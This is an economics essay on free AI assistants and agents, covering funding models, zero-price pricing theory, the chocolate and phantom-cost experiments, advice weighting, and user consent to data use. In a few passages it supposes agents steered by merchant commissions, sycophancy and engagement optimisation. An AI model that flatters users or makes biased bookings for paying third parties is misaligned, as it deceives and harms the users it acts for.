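# Free AI agents: what a price of zero does to user scrutiny, consent and provider incentives

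## Who pays for a free AI agent

An AI assistant answers questions and gives advice in conversation. An AI agent also acts for its user, for example by calling other software, booking a table or buying a ticket. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer both, and most users pay nothing. ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant and the largest of these services, had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026 and just over 100 million paying subscribers, or roughly one user in twelve (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026).

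"Free" means only that the user pays no money. Somebody still pays for the computation behind every answer, which runs on expensive chips. Delrahim, in *I'm Free*, a 2019 speech as head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, called "zero-price" the more accurate word. Zero-price provision is the supply of a service for no money, whatever else the user gives in return. Users often do give something, and Newman's *Antitrust in Zero-Price Markets* describes customers trading attention or personal information for access. The attention cost of a service is what the user gives up by looking at advertising, and its information cost is what the user gives up by handing over personal data.

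### Where the money comes from

Subscribers pay part of the cost of free agents. A freemium service offers a free basic plan beside paid plans with more or better service, and the subscribers, often a small fraction of all users, subsidise the rest. In its September release notes, for example, OpenAI (2026) gave ChatGPT's cheapest paid plan, Go, up to three hours of voice a day with a smaller model. The next plan up, Plus, got the same hours with the full model, and the $200-a-month plan had no limit. Subscriptions reward a provider for keeping subscribers satisfied enough to renew, but also for holding something back from the free plan, because without visible limits on that plan, nobody would have a reason to upgrade.

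Advertisers pay for attention, and they pay more for attention that leads to a purchase. So a provider earns more from ads when people spend longer on the service, when their conversations are close to a buying decision, and when it shows more ads per unit of use (a higher ad load). ChatGPT began to carry ads in 2026 with a promise of "answer independence", meaning that advertisers do not influence what the assistant says. The ads appear on the Free and Go plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), so some paying users also see ads.

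A merchant can instead pay a commission on each sale. This arrangement is older than AI. Delrahim's examples include OpenTable, which lets diners book for free and charges the restaurant. It easily suits an agent that books and buys. Commissions reward the provider for completing transactions and for steering them towards merchants who pay, including through sponsored recommendations, which favour a product because its seller has paid.

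User data is also worth money, though less visibly. Providers can use conversations to train their next model or target ads more precisely. A provider that relies on the value of this data has a reason to collect more of it, keep it longer and write terms that permit wide use.

Investors cover the costs that revenue does not. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts showing that the company had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs in 2025, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. More than half of those costs were for research and development, so the loss does not measure what free users cost to serve. Still, payments from all customers covered well under half of the company's spending.

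Investors reward growth now and a believable plan to charge somebody later. When OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round in February 2026, it also announced that it had 900 million weekly users, Search Engine Land reported. The plan to charge is less certain. Delrahim cited a survey, which his office had not scrutinised, in which 84 to 87% of respondents said they would leave Facebook if it cost a dollar a month. People often don't follow through on what they tell surveys, but a provider that starts free still has reason to worry about losing users if it begins to charge.

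### How many users pay

A much larger share of users pay in the United States than worldwide. In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month (*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, 2026). The table gives the percentage of each platform's users on a paid plan.

| Platform | User pays | Employer or school pays | Any paid plan |
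| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 23 | 11 | 34 |
| ChatGPT | 25 | 7 | 32 |
| Perplexity | 21 | 9 | 31 |
| Copilot | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Grok | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Gemini | 12 | 6 | 18 |

These figures are probably too high. Zou, of the company Profound, recruited respondents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and weighted the answers to match the age and education of American AI users. This weighting cannot correct for a panel that is more interested in software than other people of the same age and education. Even so, about two-thirds or more of users on every platform in the table were on a free plan.

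The share of ChatGPT users worldwide who pay has grown more slowly than the headline subscriber totals. About 35 million people, or 5% of weekly users, paid in July 2025, according to Channels TV's *OpenAI Projects 220-Million-Paying ChatGPT Users By 2030*. By February 2026 there were more than 50 million consumer subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, still under 6%. The December total of 100 million covers both consumer and business plans, and OpenAI has not published the split between the two. OpenAI projected that the share would reach 8.5% in 2030, which would leave more than nine in ten users on the free version.

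### Why a company would choose a price of zero

A two-sided platform is a business that serves two groups, such as users and advertisers, and sets a price for each with the other in mind. Rochet and Tirole (2005), in *Two-Sided Markets*, give a stricter test: a market is two-sided if moving a dollar of the platform's charge from one group to the other, while keeping the total charge per transaction fixed, changes the number of transactions. A sales tax fails this test because the shelf price adjusts to offset any change in whether the shop or the customer formally owes the tax. An assistant with advertising passes because a user charged an extra dollar cannot recover it from the advertisers.

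The main result concerns cost. When a user leaves, the platform saves the cost of serving that user and also loses whatever the other side was paying to reach them. The relevant cost of a user is therefore c − a, where c is the cost of service and a is the money that the user brings in from elsewhere. With that substitution the ordinary rule for a monopolist's price still holds:

(p − (c − a)) / p = 1/η

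Here p is the price to the user and η is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by one percent. If a is larger than c, the cost of a user is negative, and the platform gains from each additional user even if it charges nothing.

Suppose a service costs $2 a month per user to run, and the maximum price each person would pay is spread evenly from $0 to $20 a month. At a price p, the fraction who sign up is (20 − p)/20. The provider earns p − 2 + a on each user, where a is its other monthly income per user. Profit per potential user is therefore (p − 2 + a)(20 − p)/20. This peaks when 20 − p equals p − 2 + a, so the most profitable price is (22 − a)/2.

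| Money from elsewhere, a | Best price | Share who sign up | Users' part of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $11 | 45% | 100% |
| $2 | $10 | 50% | 83% |
| $10 | $6 | 70% | 38% |
| $20 | $1 | 95% | 5% |
| $22 | $0 | 100% | 0% |

Each extra dollar from advertisers or merchants takes fifty cents off the user's price. Rochet and Tirole call the general pattern a "topsy-turvy principle". Whatever allows a high price on one side tends to call for a low price on the other, because attracting members of the low-price side becomes more valuable. They give free newspapers and free television as examples. The provider in the bottom row has a reason to keep its users, since it loses $20 a month whenever one leaves, but it values them entirely for what other people will pay to reach them.

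The $22 threshold for outside money is more than the keenest user in the example would pay. It depends heavily on how many people would pay very little. If willingness to pay still averages $10 but follows an exponential distribution, with many people who would pay little and a few who would pay a lot, the best price becomes 12 − a, which reaches zero at $12 of outside money.

Advertising revenue from ChatGPT is far below either number. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and weekly users at more than a billion, or about eight cents per user per month. A single-price model with advertising as the only outside money would therefore not predict a free ChatGPT. Possible upgrades, the value of data and investors' hopes have to make up the difference. A company that sells several plans can also charge keen users without charging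 everyone.

OpenAI forecast that tens of millions of subscribers would downgrade from its $20 plan to its $8 plan with ads, and hoped to earn more from the larger audience, according to Muppidi in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*.

### Why the price seldom goes below zero

If a exceeds $22, the formula gives a negative price, meaning that the provider should pay people to use the service. In the example, this would be pointless because everybody already signs up at a price of zero. Real populations also contain many people with no use for the product, and *The Specialness of Zero* (Gans, 2019) bases its explanation of zero prices on them. Earlier models of platforms had mostly assumed that prices could not be negative, whereas Gans derived the zero price.

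The argument assumes free disposal, which means that anyone can ignore a product they don't want. Nobody therefore values the product at less than zero, and many people value it at exactly zero. These people have no reason to sign up when the product is free, but they all would if they were paid even a penny, so zero is the lowest price that keeps them out. They hurt the provider if they cost more to serve than they bring in. Suppose that 100 real users each earn the provider $5 a month, and that 300 people who come only for the payment attract no advertising and each cost $2 a month to serve. Paying the penny would turn a monthly profit of $500 into a loss of about $100.

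This holds only if the last real user is still worth having, people who value the product more are also worth more to the provider, and serving the whole population costs more than it brings in. It also depends on what people do when they are indifferent. If they sign up for anything free, a price of zero already attracts people who get nothing out of the product, so a provider chooses zero only when it wants them. In Gans's model, competition can push the price below zero. The result can be worse for society than a monopolist's price of zero, because firms end up serving too many of these people.

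Some companies set negative prices, meaning they pay people to use a product, when they can guard against abuse. Gans gives the example of Microsoft, which rewarded people for searching with Bing. Microsoft made users opt in, required a minimum number of searches, capped the daily reward and checked for nonsense queries. A company that paid people to chat with an assistant would also have to guard against fake use, and its computing bill would be larger because a script can hold conversations all night.

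When every rival charges zero, none can win users with a lower price, so they compete on other things. Delrahim lists quality, innovation and privacy, and notes that listeners choose between radio stations partly by how much advertising they carry. AI services can similarly offer better models, higher usage limits, less advertising and more protective data terms. A user notices a slow answer or a usage limit the same day, but has to look up what happens to a conversation afterwards. Competition on data terms can therefore be weak even when users care about them, as Zou's respondents said they did.

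### Answering and acting

In economics, an agent is anyone who acts for somebody else, and the principal is the party the agent ought to act for. When an estate agent sells a house, for example, the seller is the principal. The relationship goes wrong when the agent knows more than the principal and would gain from a different outcome, for instance because a third party is paying. The user is the obvious principal of a free AI agent, but the provider built it and a merchant may be funding it.

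If an assistant suggests five hotels in Lisbon and lists one first because of a commission, the user can still compare prices elsewhere and choose another before spending any money. An agent with a payment card books a room and sends a confirmation without showing the hotels it passed over, so the user has already been charged for any biased choice. The agent may also need access to the user's calendar, inbox and bank card to do the job, which would give it far more personal information than a chat would.

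An agent that works faithfully for its user can check more than the user would, comparing two hundred hotels when the user would have looked at four. Using an agent can do the user more good or more harm, depending on whose interests the agent serves. For now, some of the most autonomous products are not free. OpenAI, for example, launched Dots, an agent that runs all the time, for paying users.

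### Three claims about free

Critics of free AI tend to run together three claims, about uptake, scrutiny and the provider's objective.

Any price cut draws in some more people. The stronger claim about free offers is that cutting a price to exactly zero raises demand more than an equal cut that leaves the price above zero. This extra demand is called the zero-price effect.

Scrutiny is the effort a user puts into checking a service's output, its terms and its provider's motives. The claim here is that people check less when they pay nothing. If so, it is also doubtful that they give informed consent, which means agreeing freely and knowing what they are agreeing to.

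The claim about the provider's objective is that offering agents for free changes what companies build. The feared results include sponsored recommendations, engagement optimisation (designing or training a system to get people to use it more) and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests).

Each of these needs its own evidence. A jump in demand when the price falls to zero doesn't show how carefully the new users read the terms, and people also skip the terms of products they have paid for. A provider could favour advertisers in its recommendations without its users becoming any less wary. An employee whose company buys Copilot pays nothing for it, so any loss of scrutiny that comes from paying nothing could appear there even though the provider has a paying customer and no advertisers to please. By contrast, a subscriber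 to ChatGPT's Go plan pays every month for a service that also earns money from ads.

The claims also need different measurements. Measuring uptake requires counting people's choices at different prices. Measuring scrutiny requires recording what people check while varying only the price, so simply comparing free and paying users is not enough. In Zou's survey, people who mainly use Claude, the platform with the highest share of payers, were younger than the main users of ChatGPT or Gemini, and more of them had high incomes. If they checked more or less than the others, price would be only one of several possible reasons. Evidence about the provider's objective has to come from the company: what it trains its models to do, what its contracts pay for, and whether the models' answers change when the payments change.

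## The chocolate experiments and what they show about free offers

The best-known evidence that people treat free things differently from cheap ones comes from experiments with chocolate. *Zero as a Special Price* (Shampanier, Mazar and Ariely, 2007) argued that a price of zero makes a product more appealing as well as less costly. *How Small is Zero Price?* (Shampan'er and Ariely, 2006), a working paper that spells the first author's name differently, had already set out the model and the main results.

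### Telling free apart from cheap

To test whether free offers have an appeal beyond their low price, Shampan'er and Ariely looked for people who gave up a better deal to get a free one. More people will take a chocolate for nothing than for a penny, but any ordinary demand curve predicts that. Even if cutting the price from a penny to nothing attracts more people than cutting it from two pennies to one, the reason could be that many people may value the chocolate at less than a penny.

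Suppose a shopper can have a cheap product X, a better product Y, or neither. The products are worth V_X and V_Y to the shopper and cost P_X and P_Y. In the standard model the shopper chooses X if it is worth more than its price and if

V_X − P_X > V_Y − P_Y

If both prices fall by the same amount, both sides of the inequality rise equally, so nobody who was buying Y has a reason to switch to X. Some people who were buying nothing may start to buy one of them. Sales of each product will therefore rise or stay the same.

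The zero-price model adds a bonus, α, to the value of any product that becomes free. If the price cut takes X to zero, X gains the bonus and Y doesn't. The buyers of Y who now switch are those whose preference for Y was smaller than the bonus:

0 < (V_Y − P_Y) − (V_X − P_X) < α

A person who values a plain chocolate at 5¢ and a truffle at 20¢ will choose the truffle when the prices are 1¢ and 15¢, because the gain is 5¢ rather than 4¢. If both prices fall by 1¢, to 0¢ and 14¢, the person should still choose the truffle, for a gain of 6¢ rather than 5¢. But if being free is worth an extra 2¢, the plain chocolate's gain rises to 7¢ and the person switches to it. Truffle sales can fall after the truffle's own price drops only in this second model, where being free adds value.

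### From the survey to the cafeteria

Shampan'er and Ariely first asked 60 people to imagine choosing between a Hershey's Kiss (a small, ordinary American chocolate), a Ferrero Rocher and nothing. They then sold Kisses and Lindt truffles at MIT. The table gives the percentage of people who chose each option.

| Experiment | Price of Kiss | Price of better chocolate | Chose Kiss | Chose better chocolate | Chose neither |
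| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey | 2¢ | 27¢ | 45 | 40 | 15 |
| Survey | 1¢ | 26¢ | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Survey | 0¢ | 25¢ | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Booth | 1¢ | 15¢ | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Booth | 0¢ | 14¢ | 42 | 19 | 39 |
| Booth | 0¢ | 10¢ | 40 | 12 | 48 |
| Cafeteria | 1¢ | 14¢ | 8 | 30 | 62 |
| Cafeteria | 0¢ | 13¢ | 31 | 13 | 56 |

In the survey, taking a penny off both prices did almost nothing until the Kiss became free.

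The booth stood in MIT's student centre, and 398 people took part. The price signs lay flat on the table so that the researchers could count people who came close enough to read them and then walked on. Among those who took a chocolate, the Kiss's share rose from 27% to 69% when it became free. In a further condition, the Kiss was still free and the truffle cost 10¢, so the truffle's price had dropped five times as much as the Kiss's. The working paper gives the Kiss's share in that condition as 64% in its text, but the percentages in its chart imply 77%. Either way, the truffle's share stayed far below the 73% it had at 15¢.

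The researchers changed the prices about every 45 minutes instead of randomising them for each person, so differences between the crowds could explain part of the gap. A free chocolate also saves people the trouble of finding a coin. To remove that advantage, the researchers put the chocolates beside the till in an MIT cafeteria, where customers were already paying for food and any charge for a chocolate was added to the bill. Among the 232 customers, the Kiss's share of the chocolates taken rose from 21% to 71% when it was free.

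Another possible explanation is that people mind paying the first penny more than the fifteenth. They might then switch to the free chocolate without treating zero as special, because saving that first penny would matter more to them than a penny off the truffle. But a cut from 2¢ to 1¢ should then also lead some people to switch, and in the survey it didn't. With about 20 people at each price, the survey could easily have missed a small shift.

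An experiment with Amazon gift certificates is more convincing. People could buy a $10 certificate or, for $7 more, a $20 one. At prices of $5 and $12, 29% took the smaller certificate, and at $1 and $8, 36% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At $0 and $7, everybody took the smaller one. At face value, they each gave up $3, because the $20 certificate was a gain of $13 and the free one was a gain of $10. In the model's terms, α was more than $3 for anyone who valued the certificates at face value. Some people evidently didn't, because about a third chose the smaller certificate even when it cost money.

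The effect also appeared in a survey about televisions. Between 40 and 43% of respondents chose the smaller set at prices from $299 down to $99, and 83% chose it when it was free. The researchers suspect that for a very expensive product, even $100 might feel like nothing.

AI companies offer a similar choice when they put a limited free plan beside a better paid one. The zero-price model predicts that some people will stay on the free plan even when the paid one would be better value for them. But the chocolate buyers chose only once, while people on a free plan can reconsider each time they reach its limits. The added appeal of a zero price also can't explain why someone picks ChatGPT over Gemini, since both have free plans.

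### Three explanations

Shampan'er and Ariely considered three reasons why a price of zero might be special, one of which was social norms. People follow different rules with friends than in shops, and a free item might seem more valuable because people apply the friendlier rules to it. If so, mentioning money should spoil the effect. To test this, the researchers offered some of 342 people a Kiss plus a penny, or a truffle for 12¢. Demand for the truffle had fallen from 38% to 16% when the Kiss became free, and it stayed at 16% when the Kiss came with a penny, so mentioning money did not spoil the effect.

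Demand for the Kiss rose from 34% to 50%, and the increase came from people who would otherwise have taken nothing. Gans expected a one-cent payment to attract similar people, who would ignore a product if it were merely free. This evidence is weaker than evidence from real sales, because the working paper's appendix lists the choices as hypothetical, although the main text presents the experiment as a repeat of the booth.

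Another possible explanation was that people find it hard to value chocolate in money. Someone who thinks a truffle is worth between 10¢ and 20¢ can't tell whether 14¢ is a good price, but can be sure that a free Kiss is a gain. The researchers tested this at Halloween with 34 children who came to one researcher's house. Each child received three Kisses and could trade some of them for a Snickers bar, so both the price and the product were chocolate. When the small bar cost one Kiss and the large bar two, 7% took the small one. When the small bar was free and the large one cost one Kiss, 70% did. The gift certificate results are also evidence against this explanation, because a $10 certificate is easy to value in dollars.

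The remaining explanation was affect, an immediate good or bad feeling about an offer. The researchers showed 243 people one offer each and asked them to circle one of five faces, from unhappy to very happy. The free Kiss scored 4.1 on average. A Kiss for 1¢, a truffle for 13¢ and a truffle for 14¢ each scored between 2.7 and 3.0.

### Making people compare first

If the good feeling drives the choice, making people think about the options should weaken the effect. The last main experiment tested this with 200 students, who made hypothetical choices. Half of them first had to rate how much more they liked the truffle than the Kiss, and how much more they would hate paying the higher price. The other half went straight to the choice.

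Making the Kiss free raised its share from 29% to 64% among the students who went straight to the choice, but only from 33% to 40% among those who answered the questions first, a rise that could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin.

Of the experiments in the paper, this one bears most directly on the claim about scrutiny. When both chocolates cost money, students chose much the same way with or without the questions. Their choices differed only when the Kiss was free and nobody had asked them to compare. The word "free" may have stopped them from making a comparison they would otherwise have made, or they may have compared the chocolates as usual and then chosen based on the pleasant feeling of a free offer. Shampan'er and Ariely recorded the choices but did not measure how much students thought about them.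 The question about taste could also have changed the result by reminding students how much they preferred the truffle, although the question about price would have had the opposite effect.

Even on the first reading, the students neglected what they already knew about two familiar chocolates, which anyone can compare without effort. A user checking an AI assistant has to look for something they don't yet know, such as an error in an answer or a payment behind a recommendation.

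### More takers, smaller helpings

*The Role of Social Norms in Zero Price effects* (Zhang, Lane and Grisolia, 2023) cites later studies in which free offers raised demand, left it unchanged or lowered it. The type of product seems to matter. A reference entry, *Zero price effect*, cites work by Hossain and Saini showing a stronger effect for things people buy for pleasure.

Part of the disagreement comes from the rule of one chocolate per person. Ariely, Gneezy and Haruvy let people take as many sweets as they liked. More people took some when the sweets were free, but most of them took only one. Shampan'er and Ariely describe an early version of that work, in which a typical MIT student took about four Starburst sweets at a penny each, and almost nobody took more than one when they were free. If 20 people out of 100 buy four sweets each at a penny, they take 80 in total, which is more than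 the 50 taken if making the sweets free leads 50 people to take one each.

Zhang and colleagues measured the social norm directly. They described people taking different quantities of a product, asked participants to rate how socially appropriate each quantity was, and paid them in a way designed to reward honest answers. As the quantity rose, the ratings fell faster for a free product than for one that cost a penny. The product's value, its scarcity and its benefit to society made little difference.

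Zhang and colleagues then ran the same situations as a field experiment. To deal with the bother of paying, they used two versions of free. In one they handed the product over, and in the other the customer paid and got an immediate refund. Making the product free often increased the number of people who took it and almost always reduced how much each of them took, and total demand fell more often than it rose. But the two versions gave markedly different results, and the refund may have made people suspicious. The researchers treat the two results as upper and lower bounds on the effect.

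A price of zero therefore does seem to bring in more users, which is the first of the three claims about free AI. How much they will use the service is harder to predict from experiments with sweets. Someone who takes a handful from a bowl may worry about the next person or about looking greedy, but other people don't see how many messages a user sends to a chatbot, and the provider sets the limit anyway.

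### When generosity looks suspicious

People sometimes turn down an offer because it seems too good, which we would not expect if free offers lowered their guard. Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray call the drawbacks that people imagine in such offers "phantom costs". They ran ten preregistered studies with 4,205 people in the United States and Iran, according to NHH's abstract for *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs*.

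In one study, people were less likely to accept a cookie if the person offering it added money. RNZ's *Too good to be true?* reports that some thought the cookie might be poisoned, or that they would owe a favour. In another study, people passed over a very cheap plane ticket for a much more expensive one. Interest in the cheap ticket rose tenfold when the researchers explained that it was cheap because the seats were uncomfortable, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Do people see overly good deals as too good to be true*.

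Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, give three conditions for this kind of suspicion: people expect the other party to be self-interested, the offer looks too generous for a self-interested party, and nobody has adequately explained it. In their own experiment, 664 Americans read about a robot or a man who pointed out a free parking spot. They were more suspicious when the offer also included $10 for parking there.

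The plain free offer was the reasonable one in both the cookie and the parking experiments. A free chatbot probably looks more like the cookie alone than the cookie with money, because people have used free email and search engines for years and can guess how the companies make money. Advertising may reduce suspicion by supplying an explanation, as the uncomfortable seats did. If so, a user who concludes that adverts pay for the service might stop wondering what else the company gets, such as personal data, though none of these experiments tested that.

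Plain free offers may also arouse some suspicion. *The Zero Price Effect(s)*, a University of Groningen seminar abstract, reports that making something free raises demand but also makes the offer less trustworthy, which puts some people off. Distrust may partly explain why 39% of the people at the MIT booth took nothing when the Kiss was free, although others may not have wanted chocolate or noticed the offer.

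People can be suspicious of an offer and still accept it. Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025), in *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, asked 855 Americans to imagine buying a used car listed at $31,500. A salesman or a sales robot offered it for either $29,900 or $5,000. The larger discount made people more suspicious but more willing to buy. They were less suspicious of the robot, which they saw as less self-interested than the salesman, but their suspicion also extended to the car and the dealership's manager.

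So a rise in uptake doesn't show that people have become more trusting. Someone can sign up for a free assistant while doubting the company behind it. The robot result is more worrying for AI agents, because a user who thinks software has no interests of its own may forget its owner's interests. The participants did at least remember the manager, but the description of the dealership had named him.

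### Do people lean more on advice they have paid for?

A user who has paid for advice might rely on it more in order to get their money's worth. Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, tested this by asking people to guess the dates of events in American history. They guessed once, saw the guess of another participant chosen at random, and guessed again. Gino measured how far they moved:

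weight of advice = |final guess − first guess| / |advice − first guess|

If someone first guesses 1950, sees advice of 1970 and settles on 1960, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

In the first study, 73 students could take or refuse advice on a set of 15 questions. Nearly all accepted it when it was free, and 56% bought it for $4. They gave paid advice an average weight of 0.72 and free advice 0.46. The buyers gave free advice a weight of only about 0.4, which suggests that the gap didn't arise just because the people who most need advice are the ones who buy it. In the second study, 88 people got the advice whether they wanted it or not, and the weights were 0.62 when they had to pay and 0.42 when they didn't.

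The third study had the cleanest design. People who wanted advice agreed to let a coin toss decide whether they paid for it. The price was $1 for some and $2 for others.

| Price if the coin came up heads | Weight of free advice | Weight of paid advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| $2 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

How accurate people rated the advice did not predict how much weight they gave it, which counts against the idea that they took a price as a sign of quality. Gino attributes the effect to sunk costs, meaning that people use what they have paid for to avoid feeling that they wasted the money. The groups were small, with 13 to 23 people each.

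The advisers knew no more than the people they advised, so on average it was best to give the advice and one's own judgment equal weight (0.5 each). People who got free advice gave it slightly too little weight. People who paid gave it too much in the first two studies and at the $2 price in the third. If the same holds for AI, subscribers may accept an assistant's answers more readily than free users do, which is the opposite of what the claim about scrutiny predicts.

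This result warrants caution. Participants had no way to check a date, so Gino measured reliance, not scrutiny. A single $4 fee just before a quiz is also much easier to remember than a subscription that renews every month. Many Co-Authors' *Living #136*, part of a project on where the data in Gino's papers came from, lists this paper without a statement from its author. The listing is not evidence of a problem, but an independent replication of the coin-toss study would be useful.

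### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomised the price of an AI assistant and measured how carefully people check its answers. Some come close, such as *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), which gave participants in an investment game free advice from an algorithm until the fourteenth and last day, when they had to pay for it. Adoption fell by 21%, even though they could name their own price. But the price changed for everyone at once, and the researchers recorded whether people took the advice, not whether they checked it.

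*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) compared people who had money at stake on their answers with people who didn't. Those with money at stake asked for AI advice much less often and were more willing to say they didn't know. In a follow-up, 853 people could not choose whether to see the advice, and having money at stake improved accuracy when the advice was present. People evidently take more care when a mistake costs them something. Free and paying users of the same assistant lose the same amount if it books the wrong flight, so the cost of an error could easily matter more than the price of the service.

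Most of the method for the missing experiment already exists. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), participants answered a question, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again, with bonuses for accuracy both times. A price experiment could use the same procedure and add a way to check the advice, such as a link to a source that takes half a minute to read. Every participant would get the same answers from the same model, including the same planted errors.

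Participants would first earn some money, so that they paid any fee with their own money. They would then say whether they were willing to pay up to $5 for the assistant. For those who said yes, a computer would randomly set the price at nothing, one cent, $1 or $5. As in Gino's coin toss, the people who paid would therefore not differ systematically from those who didn't. Comparing nothing with one cent would isolate the effect of zero, and comparing one cent with $5 would show the effect of a higher price.

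This leaves out people who would use an assistant only if it were free, and they may be the most important group. A free plan could attract many casual users who rarely check anything. The average free user would then check less than the average subscriber, even if price changed nobody's habits. A second part of the experiment would therefore offer the assistant to other people at a randomly chosen fixed price, which they could accept or decline. Comparing the two parts would separate the effect of paying from the effect of who signs up.

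*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier studies of AI errors by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance, and a price experiment would need to measure all three. A user can doubt an answer without opening the source, or open the source and still accept the error. Researchers should also count correct answers that users reject, since someone who distrusts everything is not checking well. They could tell some participants that advertisers pay for the assistant and give others no explanation, to test whether a stated reason for the price removes suspicion.

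The sample would have to be much larger than Gino's. Suppose 50% of paying users and 40% of free users check a particular answer. The experiment would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a gap of five percentage points, it would need nearly 1,600 in each group. It should also run for several weeks, because a fee that people remember on the first day may have no effect by the thirtieth.

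Researchers could give an agent a small budget and a shopping task, and record whether users look at the rejected options before approving the purchase.

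## What users agree to when they pay with data

More than 80% of the American AI users in Zou's June 2026 survey were concerned about how companies use their conversations. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on those conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Most users have therefore agreed to terms without knowing one of the main things the terms allow, which is hard to call informed consent.

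Zou also counted how many of five protective steps each person had taken: using temporary chats, deleting their history, changing the memory settings, using an assistant without signing in, and paying for a plan for privacy reasons. In a regression that held other attitudes and characteristics fixed, people who knew their assistant's training policy had taken 0.34 more steps than people who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more steps. Zou concludes that people fail to protect themselves mainly because they lack information.

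That conclusion is slightly stronger than the results justify. A two-point increase in concern predicts as many protective steps as knowing the policy does. Knowledge is only slightly the better predictor, with a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 6.1, compared with 5.8 for concern. The model explains just 18% of the variation. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because someone who opens the settings to delete their history may come across the training switch. Researchers could settle whether knowledge changes what people do by telling a random half of users about the policy and comparing the two groups.

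### Pizza for email addresses

The "privacy paradox" is the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. Athey, Catalini and Tucker studied it in *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), using a project that offered MIT undergraduates $100 each in bitcoin. They asked the students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students a free pizza to share with those friends. Students offered pizza were less likely to protect their friends by entering invalid addresses, even if they had said they cared about privacy.

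The students also had to choose a digital wallet for the bitcoin. The order in which the wallets appeared influenced their choices, often against their stated privacy preferences. Students who saw reassuring but irrelevant information about encryption did less to avoid surveillance of their transactions.

A free assistant similarly offers something pleasant now in exchange for information whose later use is hard to picture. The experiment is evidence that a small reward can persuade people to hand over personal data. It didn't test whether a price of exactly zero makes people agree to more than a very low price would, because nobody had to choose between a free pizza and one that cost a penny. The students were also giving away their friends' addresses, which may have been easier than giving away their own secrets.

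### Putting a dollar value on privacy

Zou's survey included an experiment to measure how much people would pay to keep their data private. Each respondent saw six pairs of imaginary AI plans and chose one plan or neither from each pair. The plans differed in monthly price and in whether human reviewers read conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou randomised the price and the features independently, so a plan with human review was no more likely to be cheap than one without it.

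The analysis used a conditional logit, a model that gives each plan a score:

U = β_review × Review + β_train × Train + β_ads × Ads + β_price × Price + ε

Review, Train and Ads equal 1 if the plan has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each β is the amount by which a feature, or an extra dollar on the price, changes the score, and ε stands for everything else that sways the choice. The person picks the plan with the higher score. If V is the score without ε, the probability of choosing plan A over plan B is

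exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

The β values have no natural unit, but dividing a feature's β by the price's β converts it to dollars. Suppose an extra dollar a month lowers a plan's score by 0.04 and human review lowers it by 0.448. Human review then lowers the score as much as adding 0.448/0.04 = $11.20 to the monthly price. If two plans cost the same and differ only in human review, about 61% of people will choose the one without it. If the plan without review costs $11.20 more, people will split evenly between the two. The two coefficients are made up for this example, but $11.20 is Zou's estimate.

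| Feature people would pay to avoid | Average value per month | Value for non-sensitive tasks | Value for highly sensitive tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | About the same | About the same |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

Zou points out that training gets most of the attention from regulators and the public, although respondents valued it least. In real products, however, training and human review overlap. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers read some chats to improve the company's models. OpenAI also allows some staff and contractors to read chats to improve its models unless the user has opted out. Turning off training therefore also stops some human review, and anyone who knew this would probably pay more than $2.97 for it.

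Turning off training doesn't remove all human readers. OpenAI's staff may still read a conversation to investigate abuse or deal with a legal matter, and Google's reviewers may still read one to protect users or the company. Respondents valued a complete absence of human readers most, but neither company's consumer terms offer it at any price.

The dollar figures are more useful as a ranking than as a forecast of spending, because respondents chose between imaginary plans with imaginary money. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites field experiments in which many shoppers refused to pay even a modest premium for a more private option. It also cites research showing that people often demand a lot of money to reveal a sensitive fact but will pay little to protect the same fact. Free assistants usually put people in the second position, because the company gets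 the data unless the user pays or makes an effort to stop it.

Zou's estimates rely on an online panel and leave out the occasions when respondents rejected both plans. Zou's employer, Profound, also has a commercial interest in this market because it sells companies information about how they appear in AI answers.

### What people will and won't hand over

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 72% of whom had free accounts. Of the respondents, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, respondents did not expect their chats to stay private, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and about 27% their mental health.

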